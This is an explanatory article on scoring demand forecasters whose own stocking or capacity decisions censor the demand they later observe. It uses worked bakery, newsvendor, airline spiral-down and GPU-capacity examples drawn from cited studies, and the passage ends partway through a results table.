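# How to score AI forecasters whose own decisions hide the outcomes

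## What does it mean for a forecaster's decisions to hide the outcome?

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product or service people will want over some period. Businesses use the estimate to decide how much to provide, and afterwards judge it against what happened. When one automated system both forecasts demand and sets the stock, its forecasts are hard to judge. A shop records what it sells, and it cannot sell more than it has. If the system orders 50 units, sales stop at 50 whether 50 people wanted one or 100 did. Statisticians call such an outcome censored, meaning that it is known only to be at or above some value. The problem is common. Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi (2017) observe in *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* that inventory managers almost never have samples of demand to work from, only sales.

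This happens wherever a decision limits what the decision-maker can later observe. A shop's stock caps its sales. An airline that limits bookings on a cheap fare sees the bookings it accepted but not the requests it would have had without the limit. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists this case alongside shop stock and caps on advertising spend. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) describes how an operator of generative AI services that provides too few graphics processors (GPUs) sees only that its capacity was full. A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

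### One bakery, five days

In an invented bakery, a software agent forecasts each day's demand for one kind of loaf, then orders five loaves more than the forecast. Demand, D, is the number of loaves the bakery would have sold that day if it hadn't run out. The limit, C, is the number of loaves the agent made available. Recorded sales, Y, are the smaller of the two, so Y = min(D, C). The sellout flag marks the days when every loaf sold, which happens when D is at least C.

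| Day | Forecast | Limit C | Demand D | Sales Y | Sellout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 45 | 50 | 36 | 36 | no |
| Tuesday | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 | yes |
| Wednesday | 45 | 50 | 75 | 50 | yes |
| Thursday | 45 | 50 | 39 | 39 | no |
| Friday | 60 | 65 | 100 | 65 | yes |

The demand column is complete only because the bakery is invented. A real bakery would know demand on Monday and Thursday, when bread was left over. On the other three days it sold out, so it would know only that demand was at least 50, 50 and 65, respectively.

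On Tuesday, exactly 50 people wanted a loaf and there were 50 loaves, so the bakery sold out without turning anyone away. Nobody could tell that day from Wednesday, when 25 people left with nothing, using the stock record alone. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, therefore treat such ties as censored, and the sellout flag here follows them. Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, study a more informative signal, a "lost sales indicator" that switches on only if demand strictly exceeded stock. It would be on for Wednesday but not for Tuesday. The difference between the two flags matters a good deal for a shop that sells four of something a week, though hardly at all for goods that sell in thousands. A reader comparing papers has to check which flag each one means.

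### How much to stock

Operations researchers call the agent's ordering decision the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. According to *The Newsvendor Problem* (Porteus, 2008), the problem arises whenever the amount needed is random, someone must set the amount available before learning how much is needed, and the costs of too much and too little are known. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth used the same reasoning to work out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals.

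Write co for the cost of one unit too many (the overage cost) and cu for the cost of one unit too few (the underage cost, usually the lost profit). A day then costs

co × max(C − D, 0) + cu × max(D − C, 0).

Suppose the agent plans to stock C units and is considering one more. If demand D exceeds C, the extra unit sells and saves cu. Otherwise, it goes unsold and costs co. Adding it lowers the expected cost when cu × P(D > C) is larger than co × P(D ≤ C), or equivalently when P(D ≤ C) is below cu/(cu + co). The best stock is therefore the cu/(cu + co) quantile of demand, which is the smallest C for which P(D ≤ C) is at least that ratio.

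A teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with numbers. A shop buys Christmas ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and clears the leftovers in January at $40. Each ornament too many costs $15 and each one too few costs $25, so the ratio is 25/(15 + 25), or 0.625. Demand is 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%. The chance that demand is at most six is 45%, below the ratio, and the chance that it is at most seven is 75%, above it, so the shop should order seven. The cost formula gives an average cost of $16 a season for an order of seven, compared with $23 for six and $21 for eight.

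The shop minimises its average cost by stocking seven, but it then sells out in 55% of seasons and turns customers away in 25%. Ordering eight would serve everyone but cost an average of $5 more a season. When demand varies continuously, the chance of selling out at the best stock level is exactly co/(cu + co), where co is the overage cost and cu is the underage cost. The University of Athens' *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* gives an example with an overage cost of 2 and an underage cost of 6, where the best stock covers demand 75% of the time and runs out the other 25%. In simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues where the two costs were equal, even the ideal policy sold out often.

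A sellout is therefore not evidence of a bad forecast. Even a system that knew the demand distribution perfectly and ordered accordingly would routinely sell out, hiding the top of that distribution. How much it hides depends on the costs of unsold stock and missed sales. A seller with high margins and goods that keep will stock generously and see nearly all its demand, while a seller of low-margin fresh fish will stock less and see less of its demand.

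Lugosi, Markakis and Neu (2017), in *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data*, point out that a manager who sells out knows neither the exact demand nor the exact cost incurred, because the underage part of the cost depends on unmet demand, which nobody recorded. Scoring the agent by its costs therefore has the same problem as scoring it by its forecasts.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

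The newsvendor rule needs a whole distribution of demand, but people often score a forecaster on a single predicted number, f, per period. The simplest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average of |f − D| over all periods. The bakery's forecasts missed by 9, 5, 30, 6 and 40 loaves, so their MAE is 18 loaves.

An error of 18 loaves is large for a village bakery and trivial for a supermarket chain, so retailers often divide by volume. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, a public dataset from a Chinese online grocer, use two such measures:

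- Weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is the sum of |f − D| divided by the sum of D. For the bakery it is 90/300, or 30%.
- Weighted percentage error (WPE) is the sum of (f − D) divided by the sum of D. It keeps the sign, so it measures bias. For the bakery it is −60/300, or −20%: the forecasts ran a fifth too low.

Overshoots and undershoots cancel in the WPE, so a forecaster with large errors in both directions can score near zero. For this reason, the WPE usually appears alongside the WAPE.

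All of these formulas use D, which the bakery doesn't know on three days out of five. Substituting sales for D gives a bias of exactly zero, because the forecasts and the sales both total 240.

The scorer also needs to use the forecast rather than the order, because the best order differs from the median forecast when shortage and surplus carry different penalties. Chen, Huang and Liu, for instance, typically give their GPU system a penalty of two for each unit of shortage and one for each unit of surplus, so its best capacity is the level that demand stays below two-thirds of the time. Measured by MAE, that capacity would look like a forecast that runs high, because MAE favours the median.

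### Censored, missing, changed

People use "we don't know what demand was" for several different situations, and the remedies differ.

Wednesday's demand at the bakery is censored. The record shows that demand was at least 50, but it could have been 50, 75 or 500. A good estimator can use this partial information.

If the till breaks and Saturday's figures are lost, Saturday's demand could have been any amount. A limit of zero is just as uninformative. A bakery that orders no rye bread learns only that demand for rye was at least zero, which it already knew. A refused loan is more like the rye bread than like Wednesday, because the lender learns nothing about whether the applicant would have repaid.

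In other cases the action changes the outcome. Suppose the agent had cut the price on Friday. The 100 people who came would have come at the lower price, and even with more stock the bakery could not have learned how many would have come at full price. Wang and colleagues found that promotions had a large effect, multiplying sales by a median of 1.43. The two problems also occur together, since deeper discounts in their data went with more frequent stockouts. A sellout can also change demand for another product, as when a customer who finds the white loaves gone buys a brown one. The bakery's sales records then understate demand for white bread and overstate demand for brown.

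The last distinction is where the limit came from. If the delivery van breaks down and brings only 50 loaves, the limit is an outside event and probably has nothing to do with how many people wanted bread that day. If the agent chose 50 because it expected a quiet day, the limit reflects the agent's own expectation about demand. The second case is action-induced censoring, in which the system under evaluation sets the limit that cuts off its own record. Chen, Huang and Liu call it prediction-induced censoring, and they argue that inventory research and econometrics have mostly assumed limits imposed from outside. That claim is too strong for inventory research, since Besbes and Muharremoglu, and also Lugosi and colleagues, study a manager whose own orders cut off the data.

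How the limit was set matters because it affects which days can reveal high demand. In the bakery's table, demand between 50 and 64 could be seen only on Friday, when the limit was higher because the agent expected a crowd. Chen, Jin and Qin analyze this situation, in which a manager stocks more when an unrecorded forecast predicts a busy day, so the high-stock days are unrepresentative. Many methods assume this doesn't happen. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026), for example, requires that each limit be set before that period's demand arrives and that demand follow the same distribution whatever the limits were. The bakery's agent meets the first condition every morning, but if its forecasts have any skill, it violates the second unless the analyst can also see what the forecasts were based on.

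Some cases fall in between. A hotel has a fixed number of rooms, which is a clearly external limit. On a platform where private hosts list their homes, supply shifts with the same market conditions that drive demand. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) points out that the limit then has to be estimated or forecast as well.

### What the log contains

How much of the hidden demand anyone can recover depends on what the business recorded. If the bakery logged only sales, its record would read 36, 50, 50, 39, 65. A reader might guess that the repeated 50 was a stock limit, but Friday's 65 looks like the best day of the week, and nothing in the log shows that sales were cut short. Much public data is like this. Wang and colleagues note that M5, Favorita and Walmart, three standard datasets for retail forecasting, have no stockout flags, so a zero can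 mean either that nobody wanted the product or that there was none to buy.

Adding a sellout flag to the sales log fixes the worst part of this problem, because it shows that the sales figures for Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday are lower bounds on demand and that those for Monday and Thursday are exact. FreshRetailNet-50K has such flags for every hour. Its stockout rate falls below 2% after the 6 a.m. restocking and climbs to 26% by 8 p.m., so evening demand is hidden most often.

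A log of sales and limits shows everything that a log of sales and sellout flags does, since a sellout is a day when Y equals C. It also shows what the agent decided on days when bread was left over. But Chen, Jin and Qin prove that, under their assumptions and taking each period separately, adding the limits to a log of sales and flags rules out no further demand distributions, because the sales figure already equals the limit on a sellout day and demand is already known on any other day. They also warn that a stock figure counts as the limit only if somebody has checked that it was the real boundary. If ten loaves are forgotten in the back room, the recorded limit is 60 but the real one is 50, and a sellout then looks like an ordinary day.

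Getting the sharper lost-sales indicator takes extra effort, because it can't be worked out by comparing sales with stock. Besbes and Muharremoglu list ways to get it: signs that prompt customers to ask staff for a missing item, sales staff who note when someone accepts a substitute, and clicks on a web page after the item has sold out. Whether the indicator is worth the effort depends on the setting. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) compares existing stocking rules. The two with the best worst-case results performed almost identically, although one uses such an indicator and the other uses only sales and past stock levels.

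Recording when stock ran out seems more useful than recording only whether it did. A bakery that sells its fiftieth and last loaf at ten in the morning has stronger evidence of unmet demand than one that sells it at closing time. A seller who knows only whether stock ran out loses some expected profit compared with one who sees all demand. *Demand Estimation and Ordering Under Censoring* reports that, in numerical tests, also recording the time removed 76.1% of that loss on average.

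## How can a forecast score perfectly and still be wrong?

Anyone scoring a forecasting agent has to choose what to compare each forecast with, and sales are the easiest choice because every shop records them. Suppose daily demand for a product is 50, 100 or 150 units with equal chance, and an agent stocks exactly what it forecasts. If it forecasts 50 every day, it sells 50 every day, because demand is never lower. Its mean absolute error is then zero against sales but 50 against demand, the average of errors of 0, 50 and 100.

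One agent forecasts 100 and stocks 100. It sells 50 on a slow day and 100 on the other days. Its average error is 16.7 against sales and 33.3 against demand. The table also shows the bias (the average of forecast minus outcome) and adds an agent that stocks for the busiest day.

| Forecast and stock | MAE against sales | MAE against demand | Bias against sales | Bias against demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
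| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 33.3 | +16.7 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | +50 | +50 |

If forecasts are scored against sales, the agent that stocks least always gets the best score. The bias column is misleading in the same way. The forecast of 100 equals average demand but appears too high, while the forecast of 50 appears to have no bias.

When the forecast f is also the stock limit and demand is D, the error against sales is f − min(D, f) = max(f − D, 0), which is the leftover stock. The metric measures unsold units but not unmet demand, so it amounts to the newsvendor cost with the underage cost set to zero. An agent that forecast zero and stocked zero would also score perfectly. Adding a small safety margin to the order doesn't help much. If both agents order five units more than they forecast, as the bakery's agent does, the worse forecaster still scores better, with an error against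 sales of 3.3 compared with 18.3 for the other agent.

The ranking can also reverse when both forecasters face the same limit. In *Tobit Exponential Smoothing*, Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2024) simulated demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, then capped recorded sales at 90. They could measure errors against true demand only because they had simulated it. Ordinary exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past figures, was 13.9 units too low on average. Its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) against demand was 23.8, compared with 19.6 for a version that allowed for the limit. But sales under that limit average about 86, so someone with only sales data would find almost no bias in the low forecast. Its root-mean-square error against sales would be about 8, while a forecaster who correctly said 100 would get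 about 16.

### Leaving out the sellouts

The usual fix is in-stock-only scoring, which measures error only in periods without a sellout. Wang and colleagues score forecasts this way on their grocery data. This method compares forecasts only with real demand, which is a clear improvement on comparing them with sales. But the periods without a sellout are not a representative sample of all periods.

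If the same product has a limit of 120, days with demand of 150 drop out. The table compares forecasts of 75 and 100 using the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors, because forecasting average demand minimises it. Under the MAE, both forecasts would score 25 on the remaining days.

| Forecast | Squared error, demand 50 | Squared error, demand 100 | Squared error, demand 150 (hidden) | MSE, in-stock days | MSE, all days |
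|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 625 | 5,625 | 625 | 2,292 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,667 |

Scoring only the days without a sellout makes the forecast of 75 look twice as good, although it is considerably worse. Demand averages 75 on those days and 100 overall, so this method rewards a forecaster for predicting demand on quiet days.

Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever demand has some chance of exceeding the limit. Average demand is a weighted average of demand on days when the limit was enough and days when it wasn't, here 75 × 2/3 + 150 × 1/3 = 100. Demand is higher on days when the limit wasn't enough, so average demand on days when it was enough must be below the overall average. Their argument is about learning from those days, but the same inequality applies to scoring on them.

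The problem is worse when the agent uses its own forecast to set the limit. The bakery's agent orders five loaves more than it forecasts, so it sells out exactly when its forecast was at least five loaves too low. Dropping the sellout days therefore removes every large underestimate and keeps every overestimate. That leaves only Monday and Thursday, when the agent forecast 45 loaves each day and demand was 36 and 39. Those two forecasts exceeded the total demand of 75 loaves by 15, a bias of +20%. The bias over the full week was −20%, so an owner who trusted the +20% figure would cut orders that were already too small.

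An agent can also understock a product so badly that the product gets no score. The agent that stocks 50 units of the product with three possible demand levels sells out every day, so there are no in-stock days to score. If a retailer averages scores over thousands of products, the ones the agent understocks most will count least, or not at all.

The size of the distortion depends on how often stock runs out and how much of the variation in demand the forecast misses. With a limit of 160, stock would never run out and there would be no distortion. In Wang and colleagues' data, sellouts are more common in rain, during discounts and later in the day, so the hours that the filter keeps differ from the others in all three respects.

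*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system with the same difficulty. Its developers trained the demand model only on periods without a stockout, and they warn that it could perform worse in use than on the test set. To limit this risk, they also used population-based estimates, which stockouts don't distort. They evaluated the system's effect by measuring medicine consumption across a panel of 1,058 facilities. Consumption can be observed even when demand can't, so this evaluation can show whether more medicine reached people, but not whether the forecasts were accurate.

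A related problem arises when people predict when one-off events will happen and a scorer grades only the predictions whose outcomes are already known. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) points out that forecasters who put more probability on early dates will get higher scores at first, because the late outcomes are not yet known. The scorer can wait for most of those outcomes, but unmet demand at a shop is never recorded.

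### Filling in the hidden demand

Another fix is to keep the sellout days and replace the missing figure with an estimate. If the estimate comes from the model being scored, the score partly compares the model with itself.

Two agents could both stock 120 of the three-demand product and hold identical records of 50, 100, and a sellout at 120. One assumes that demand on the sellout day was exactly 120, so it fills in 120 and forecasts the average, 90. The other correctly fills in 150 and forecasts the average, 100. When each agent is scored against its own completed record, the forecast of 90 has an MSE of 867 and the forecast of 100 has an MSE of 1,667. Against true demand, the MSEs are 1,767 and 1,667. The better forecast scores worse on the agents' own records because filling in 150 instead of 120 makes the record more spread out.

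Both agents also show exactly zero bias against their own completed records, because each forecasts the average of the numbers it filled in. The first agent's forecast is ten units too low, but this check cannot reveal it. The score still has some meaning, because it uses real demand on two days in three. The agents grade themselves only on the sellout days, which are also the days when they disagree.

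Giving both agents the same filled-in figures stops them from grading themselves, but the result then depends on whoever chose the figures. If an outsider fills in 120 for both, the forecast of 90 still scores better, 867 to 967. If the outsider fills in 150, the forecast of 100 scores better.

Chen and colleagues use a self-made estimate of this kind to train their system for allocating GPUs. When demand exceeds the capacity a, the system has to judge how large the shortage was. It assumes that demand follows a bell curve with its own estimated mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives an expected shortage of

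μ + σλ(z) − a, where z = (a − μ)/σ.

Here λ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by the area under the curve to the right of z. If capacity equals the estimated mean, λ is about 0.8. With a mean of 100 units and the same recorded shortage, a model that puts the standard deviation at 20 will estimate a shortage of 16 units, and one that puts it at 40 will estimate 32.

Chen and colleagues say that skipping the hidden steps or imputing the missing demand is flawed, although their own formula is a kind of imputation. They deliberately make it harsh, multiplying the penalty by a factor that grows with each consecutive shortage, to push the system towards more capacity. That may be sensible for training, but it would be a poor measure of accuracy. In their tests, they instead replay complete demand traces from Alibaba, hide the excess demand from the system, and score the system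 against the full trace.

### People make the same mistake

Experiments suggest that human reviewers may miss the problem too, even when the sellouts are clearly marked. Daniel Feiler, Jordan Tong and Richard Larrick named this error censorship bias in *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* (2013). People with this bias rely too heavily on a cut-off sample when they judge the population it came from. Feiler's doctoral thesis, *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (2012), which draws on work with Tong and Larrick, describes the experimental designs in detail.

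In one experiment, 108 undergraduates who had taken a statistics course watched 30 periods of a newspaper's sales, with a flag marking each sellout. They knew that demand followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, and had to estimate its mean, which was 575. The experimenters set the stock at a low, medium or high level, enough to meet demand 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Participants' estimates averaged 530.0, 547.6 and 567.7, respectively, so they guessed lower when sellouts hid demand more often.

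Participants could have done better with the records they had, because a standard statistical correction, given the same sales and flags, produced estimates that did not differ significantly from the true mean. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but too little. With the lowest stock, their final estimates were 33 units above the average sales they had seen, but average sales at that stock level should fall about 83 units short of mean demand.

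In that experiment somebody else chose the stock. Feiler then had 76 MBA and doctoral students place the orders themselves, so that their own decisions could hide demand. An unsold paper and a missed sale cost the same, so the best order was the mean demand. Among participants who had to learn the mean, those who saw only sales underestimated it by 27.9 units and ordered 31.1 too few, compared with 4.4 and 7.0 for those who also saw demand. Telling participants the true mean removed the effect.

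A third experiment, with 147 MBA students, tested whether people do better if they estimate the hidden demand themselves. Participants who saw only sales ended up underestimating mean demand by 38.2 units. Those who saw sales but also had to write down an estimate of each day's demand underestimated the mean by only 12.5 units. Yet this second group's final orders were 12.9 units above mean demand. Feiler suggests they may have stocked more to avoid sellouts and so make the estimating easier.

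People can still make mistakes when they know the demand distribution. In *Observation Bias*, Rudi and Drake (2014) told every participant that demand had a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 400. They analyzed orders from 269 students in Norway, who each placed 50 orders right after a 90-minute lecture on the newsvendor problem. Some students sold a high-margin product and others a low-margin one. Within each group, some saw full demand and others saw only sales.

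| Product | Best order | Average order, demand visible | Average order, only sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low margin | 730 | 837 | 690 |
| High margin | 1,270 | 1,081 | 964 |

Hiding the excess lowered orders by 146 units for the low-margin product and 117 for the high-margin one, although it gave participants no new information about demand. This conflicts with Feiler's result for a known mean. A difference in the tasks may explain the conflict. Feiler's participants could simply order the mean shown on their screens, whereas Rudi and Drake's had to work out how far to depart from it without having been taught the formula, so recent sales may have influenced them more.

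Lower orders sometimes came with lower costs. With the high-margin product, hiding excess demand raised the average expected cost of shortages and leftovers from 2,231 to 2,603. With the low-margin product, it cut the cost from 1,993 to 1,801. Most of that saving arose because participants who saw only sales changed their orders less from one period to the next. The lower average order saved little, and that effect was not statistically significant. A manager can therefore misread demand and still see better results, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

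Supermarket staff seem to behave similarly with real stock. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä analysed 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three European stores, where employees could change the orders an automated system proposed. When a product had sold out in the previous week, employees reduced the proposed order 21% of the time, compared with 15% otherwise. After adjusting for other influences, the gap shrank to 1.9 percentage points, on a base rate of 8.6% of all decisions. The estimated chance of another stockout was 0.37 when a cut followed a recent stockout and 0.15 when it didn't.

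A second dataset, from two other stores a year later, gives similar raw figures. Of 128 cuts made soon after a stockout, 51 (40%) ended in another stockout, compared with 14% of the other 714 cuts. Some of that gap may come from products that sell out often whatever anyone orders, and the data don't record what employees were thinking. But the pattern fits the laboratory results. An employee who mistakes last week's sales for last week's demand will see a sound proposal as too large.

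## What happens when the system learns from its own censored records?

The forecasts in the last section stayed fixed, but in practice a business refits its forecasting model every week or month, using sales that its earlier forecasts limited. Low stock produces low sales records, which lower the next forecast and therefore the next order. Researchers call this loop spiral-down.

### The loop, round by round

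Daily demand for the product is 50, 100 or 150 with equal chance. The agent starts with a forecast of 100, the correct average, and always stocks what it forecasts. After many days, it uses its average sales as its new forecast. It sold 50 on a third of the days and 100 on the rest, so the new forecast is 83.3. With 83.3 in stock, it sells 50 on slow days and 83.3 on all others, and average sales fall to 72.2.

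| Round | Forecast and stock | MAE against sales | MAE against demand | Unmet demand per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 7.4 | 42.6 | 35.2 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 4.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| 5 | 59.9 | 3.3 | 46.7 | 43.4 |
| 6 | 56.6 | 2.2 | 47.8 | 45.6 |

If the current forecast is f, the next one is (50 + 2f)/3. The distance above 50 shrinks by a third each time, so the forecast approaches 50, the measured error approaches zero and the true error approaches 50.

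Each cut looks like a sensible correction. In the first round, the forecast exceeds average sales by 16.7 units, and the refit lowers it by that amount. With less stock, more demand goes unrecorded, so the forecast is again too high compared with average sales, this time by 11.1 units, and the next refit removes that difference too. A manager tracking the error from month to month would see steady improvement. The manager couldn't detect the problem from the sellout rate either, because it stays at two days in three through all six rounds while unmet demand nearly triples.

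Leaving out the sellout days makes the forecast fall faster. With 100 in stock, the only days without a sellout are those with demand of 50, so the second forecast would already be 50.

### What a safety margin does

Few businesses stock exactly what they forecast. If the agent always adds five units, its forecast stops falling at 60. With a margin of 25 it stops at 87.5, and with a margin of 50 it never leaves 100, because a stock of 150 covers every day's demand. Wherever it stops, the forecast equals average sales, so its bias measured against sales is zero. *Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty* (Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2012) studies systems that order a quantile of their past records while ignoring how their orders affect those records. It shows that such a system can settle where its model appears consistent with the data but its decisions are arbitrarily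 bad.

Inventory software often calculates the margin from the spread of past records, and sellouts shrink the spread as well as the average. Demand for this product has a standard deviation of 40.8, but with a stock of 100, the standard deviation of sales is only 23.6. Suppose the agent assumes a bell curve and stocks the average plus k standard deviations, where k is 0.52 for a target of meeting all demand on 70% of days and 0.84 for a target of 80%. With the 70% target, stock falls from 100 to 95.7, then 91.8, and eventually to 50. With the 80% target, it settles at about 107, which is still too low because it meets all demand on only two days in three. Stock collapses if the target is below about 76%.

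Instead of fitting a bell curve, an agent could order a quantile of its recorded sales. Below the limit, sales and demand have the same distribution, so this quantile is the true demand quantile or the current limit, whichever is lower. The order therefore doesn't drift steadily down. But it can't rise either, because no recorded sale can exceed the limit. If the agent refits only on recent records, a run of quiet days can lower the order permanently, however busy later days are.

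### The loop in simulated shops

Pedregal and Trapero (*Censored Data Forecasting*, 2024) ran the loop for a simulated year. Each day the system forecast demand, stocked enough to meet demand on a target share of days, recorded sales, which could not exceed the stock, and updated its forecast. One version applied ordinary exponential smoothing to sales. Another used Tobit exponential smoothing, which treats sales on a sellout day as a lower bound on demand. The next section explains the estimation.

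| Target share of days with all demand met | Achieved, ordinary | Achieved, Tobit | Lost sales, ordinary | Lost sales, Tobit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.9% | 75.1% | 3,522 | 639 |
| 90% | 76.0% | 85.4% | 690 | 261 |
| 95% | 87.7% | 93.1% | 229 | 126 |
| 99% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 21 | 12 |

At the 80% target, ordinary smoothing left 1,596 units unsold over the year, compared with 2,914 for the Tobit version, but that saving doesn't make up for its lost sales. An 80% target makes sense when a missing unit costs four times as much as a surplus one. At that ratio, the year's cost is about 15,700 with ordinary smoothing and 5,500 with the Tobit version. A third version, which also used hourly sales, cut lost sales to 393 units and unsold stock to 2,322.

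In a similar test, Pedregal and colleagues treated a year of real daily sales of hobby goods in Wisconsin, from the M5 dataset, as the true demand. With a 70% target, both methods went five weeks without a stockout, so their records matched demand exactly. Both then forecast badly in the fifth week and ran out. The Tobit version recovered, but ordinary smoothing never did, and the results table leaves its errors blank because its forecasts had become meaningless. With an 80% target, ordinary smoothing did not break down, but its forecasts were 42.3 units too low on average, compared with 6.6 for the Tobit version.

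At a 99% target the two were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.1 units too low. Stocking well above the forecast kept nearly all demand visible, so there was little to correct. But ordinary smoothing left 118,019 units unsold at the 99% target, compared with 31,148 at the 80% target. These results come from one series with fairly stable demand, and the target at which the loop starts will differ for other series.

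Pedregal and Trapero concede that a total collapse is unrealistic, because any inventory manager would override the forecasts. Milder understocking is harder to spot. The supermarket employees described in the previous section also cut proposed orders more often after a stockout, which would reinforce the feedback loop.

### The airline version

The name comes from airlines, where it describes a related loop with a different cause. An airline sells seats on the same flight at a high and a low fare, and holds some back for high-fare customers. The number it holds back is the protection level. Under Littlewood's rule, published in 1972, the best protection level is the 1 − f2/f1 quantile of high-fare demand, where f1 is the high fare and f2 the low one. This is the newsvendor rule applied to seats, since protecting one seat too many loses a low fare and protecting one too few loses the difference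 between the fares.

Littlewood's rule assumes that each fare has its own customers. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) model what happens when this assumption is false and the airline keeps re-estimating high-fare demand from past high-fare sales. Some customers buy only the high fare and some only the low one. Others would pay the high fare but "buy down" to the low one whenever it is available. If the airline offers more low-fare seats, these flexible customers take them and high-fare sales drop. The airline then lowers its estimate of high-fare demand, protects fewer seats for that fare, and so offers still more at the low fare.

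*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a master's thesis that restates the main proofs, works through a simple case. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers want to fly. Each would pay 400 but will take a 100 fare if one is available. The airline starts by reserving all 60 seats for the 400 fare, sells 50 and earns 20,000.

| Flight | Protection level | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue |
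|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

After 50 high-fare sales, the airline protects 50 seats on the second flight and sells the other ten at the low fare. The protection level falls more slowly over time because the airline sets it at the 75% quantile of all its records, so a new low must make up three-quarters of them before the level drops again.

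The airline's records in this example are misleading because they show a customer willing to pay 400 as the buyer of a 100 ticket. The records aren't censored, since the airline turns nobody away and counts every customer. A shop could stop its own spiral by logging every request it couldn't meet, but such a log wouldn't help this airline. An airline that sees only its sales can have both problems at once.

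The feedback loop can also raise the protection level or leave it unchanged. Cooper and colleagues prove that when every customer is flexible and demand is fixed, the result depends on the number of customers. If there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level falls to zero. If the numbers are equal, it stays the same. If there are more customers than seats and the airline records them all, it rises until everyone pays the high fare.

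In another of their results, demand is random and the fares can determine whether the protection level rises or falls. Suppose recorded high-fare demand follows a bell curve centred on the current protection level, with a known standard deviation σ, and the airline averages all its records and applies Littlewood's rule. After flight k, the protection level changes by an average of σz/k, where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the 1 − f2/f1 quantile. These steps get smaller, but the sum of 1/k has no upper bound, so the protection level keeps falling if the low fare f2 is more than half the high fare f1, which makes z negative, and keeps rising if it is less than half. Cooper and colleagues accept that the bell curve is unrealistic here and analyse it because so many others have used it.

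A conference version of the paper, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), includes a simulation with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 low-fare customers arrive first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who buy only the high fare. The best protection level is 95. An airline that wrongly assumed there were only two groups of 75 would choose 70 and stay there if it never updated. When the airline did update from its high-fare sales, the protection level fell from 100 to the worst possible level in all ten simulated runs, leaving the airline worse off than if it had never updated.

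The losses depend on how many customers are flexible. Revenue falls by 75% in Eijken's example, where every customer is flexible, and by about 7% in Eijken's simulation with all three kinds of customer. In that simulation, a version of the booking rule that accounts for buying down weakens the spiral but doesn't stop it.

### Does clean history prevent it?

A system may also have older records from a time when nothing was hidden. Chen and colleagues, in their work on GPU capacity, consider a learner that mixes the two. A share 1 − ρ of its data is complete history. The remaining share ρ comes from recent periods with capacity A, and the learner drops the periods in which demand exceeded capacity. Its estimate of average demand is then

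(1 − ρ) × E[D] + ρ × E[D | D ≤ A],

where E[D] is true average demand and E[D | D ≤ A] is the average over periods when capacity was enough. As with in-stock-only scoring, dropping the shortages lowers the average, so any amount of recent data pulls the estimate below the truth. Even a learner that starts with capacity exactly equal to average demand will move down.

This proves that a drift begins, but not that it ends in collapse. Suppose demand is 50, 100 or 150, capacity starts at 100, and half the data is recent. Only the recent periods with demand of 50 or 100 survive, and they average 75. The historical average is 100, so the learner lowers capacity to 87.5. Now only the periods with demand of 50 survive, and capacity falls to 75. It stays there because the historical average still makes up half the estimate. Chen and colleagues call the slide into a "censoring trap" inevitable even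 with historical data, which is more than their proof supports.

Their own system has three parts. A neural network, trained on complete history and then frozen, forecasts the mean and spread of demand. A second network sets how many multiples of the spread to add as a buffer, and it learns from the deliberately harsh shortage estimates described earlier. A fast correction then raises capacity after each shortage and lowers it after each surplus.

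They tested it on three Alibaba traces. The first covers 31 days of GPU requests for a recommendation service, with a strong daily pattern. The second covers 23 hours of GPU memory use by an image-generation service, whose peak is 5.2 times its mean. The third covers the same 23 hours and adds a measure of how busy the GPUs were. In most comparisons they replaced one or two parts of their system with a rival method and kept the rest. The table gives what they call regret, the total cost with shortages weighted double.

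| Method | Recommendation | Images, extra data | Images, memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Forecaster: Temporal Fusion Transformer | 30.3 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Forecaster: Informer | 37.5 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
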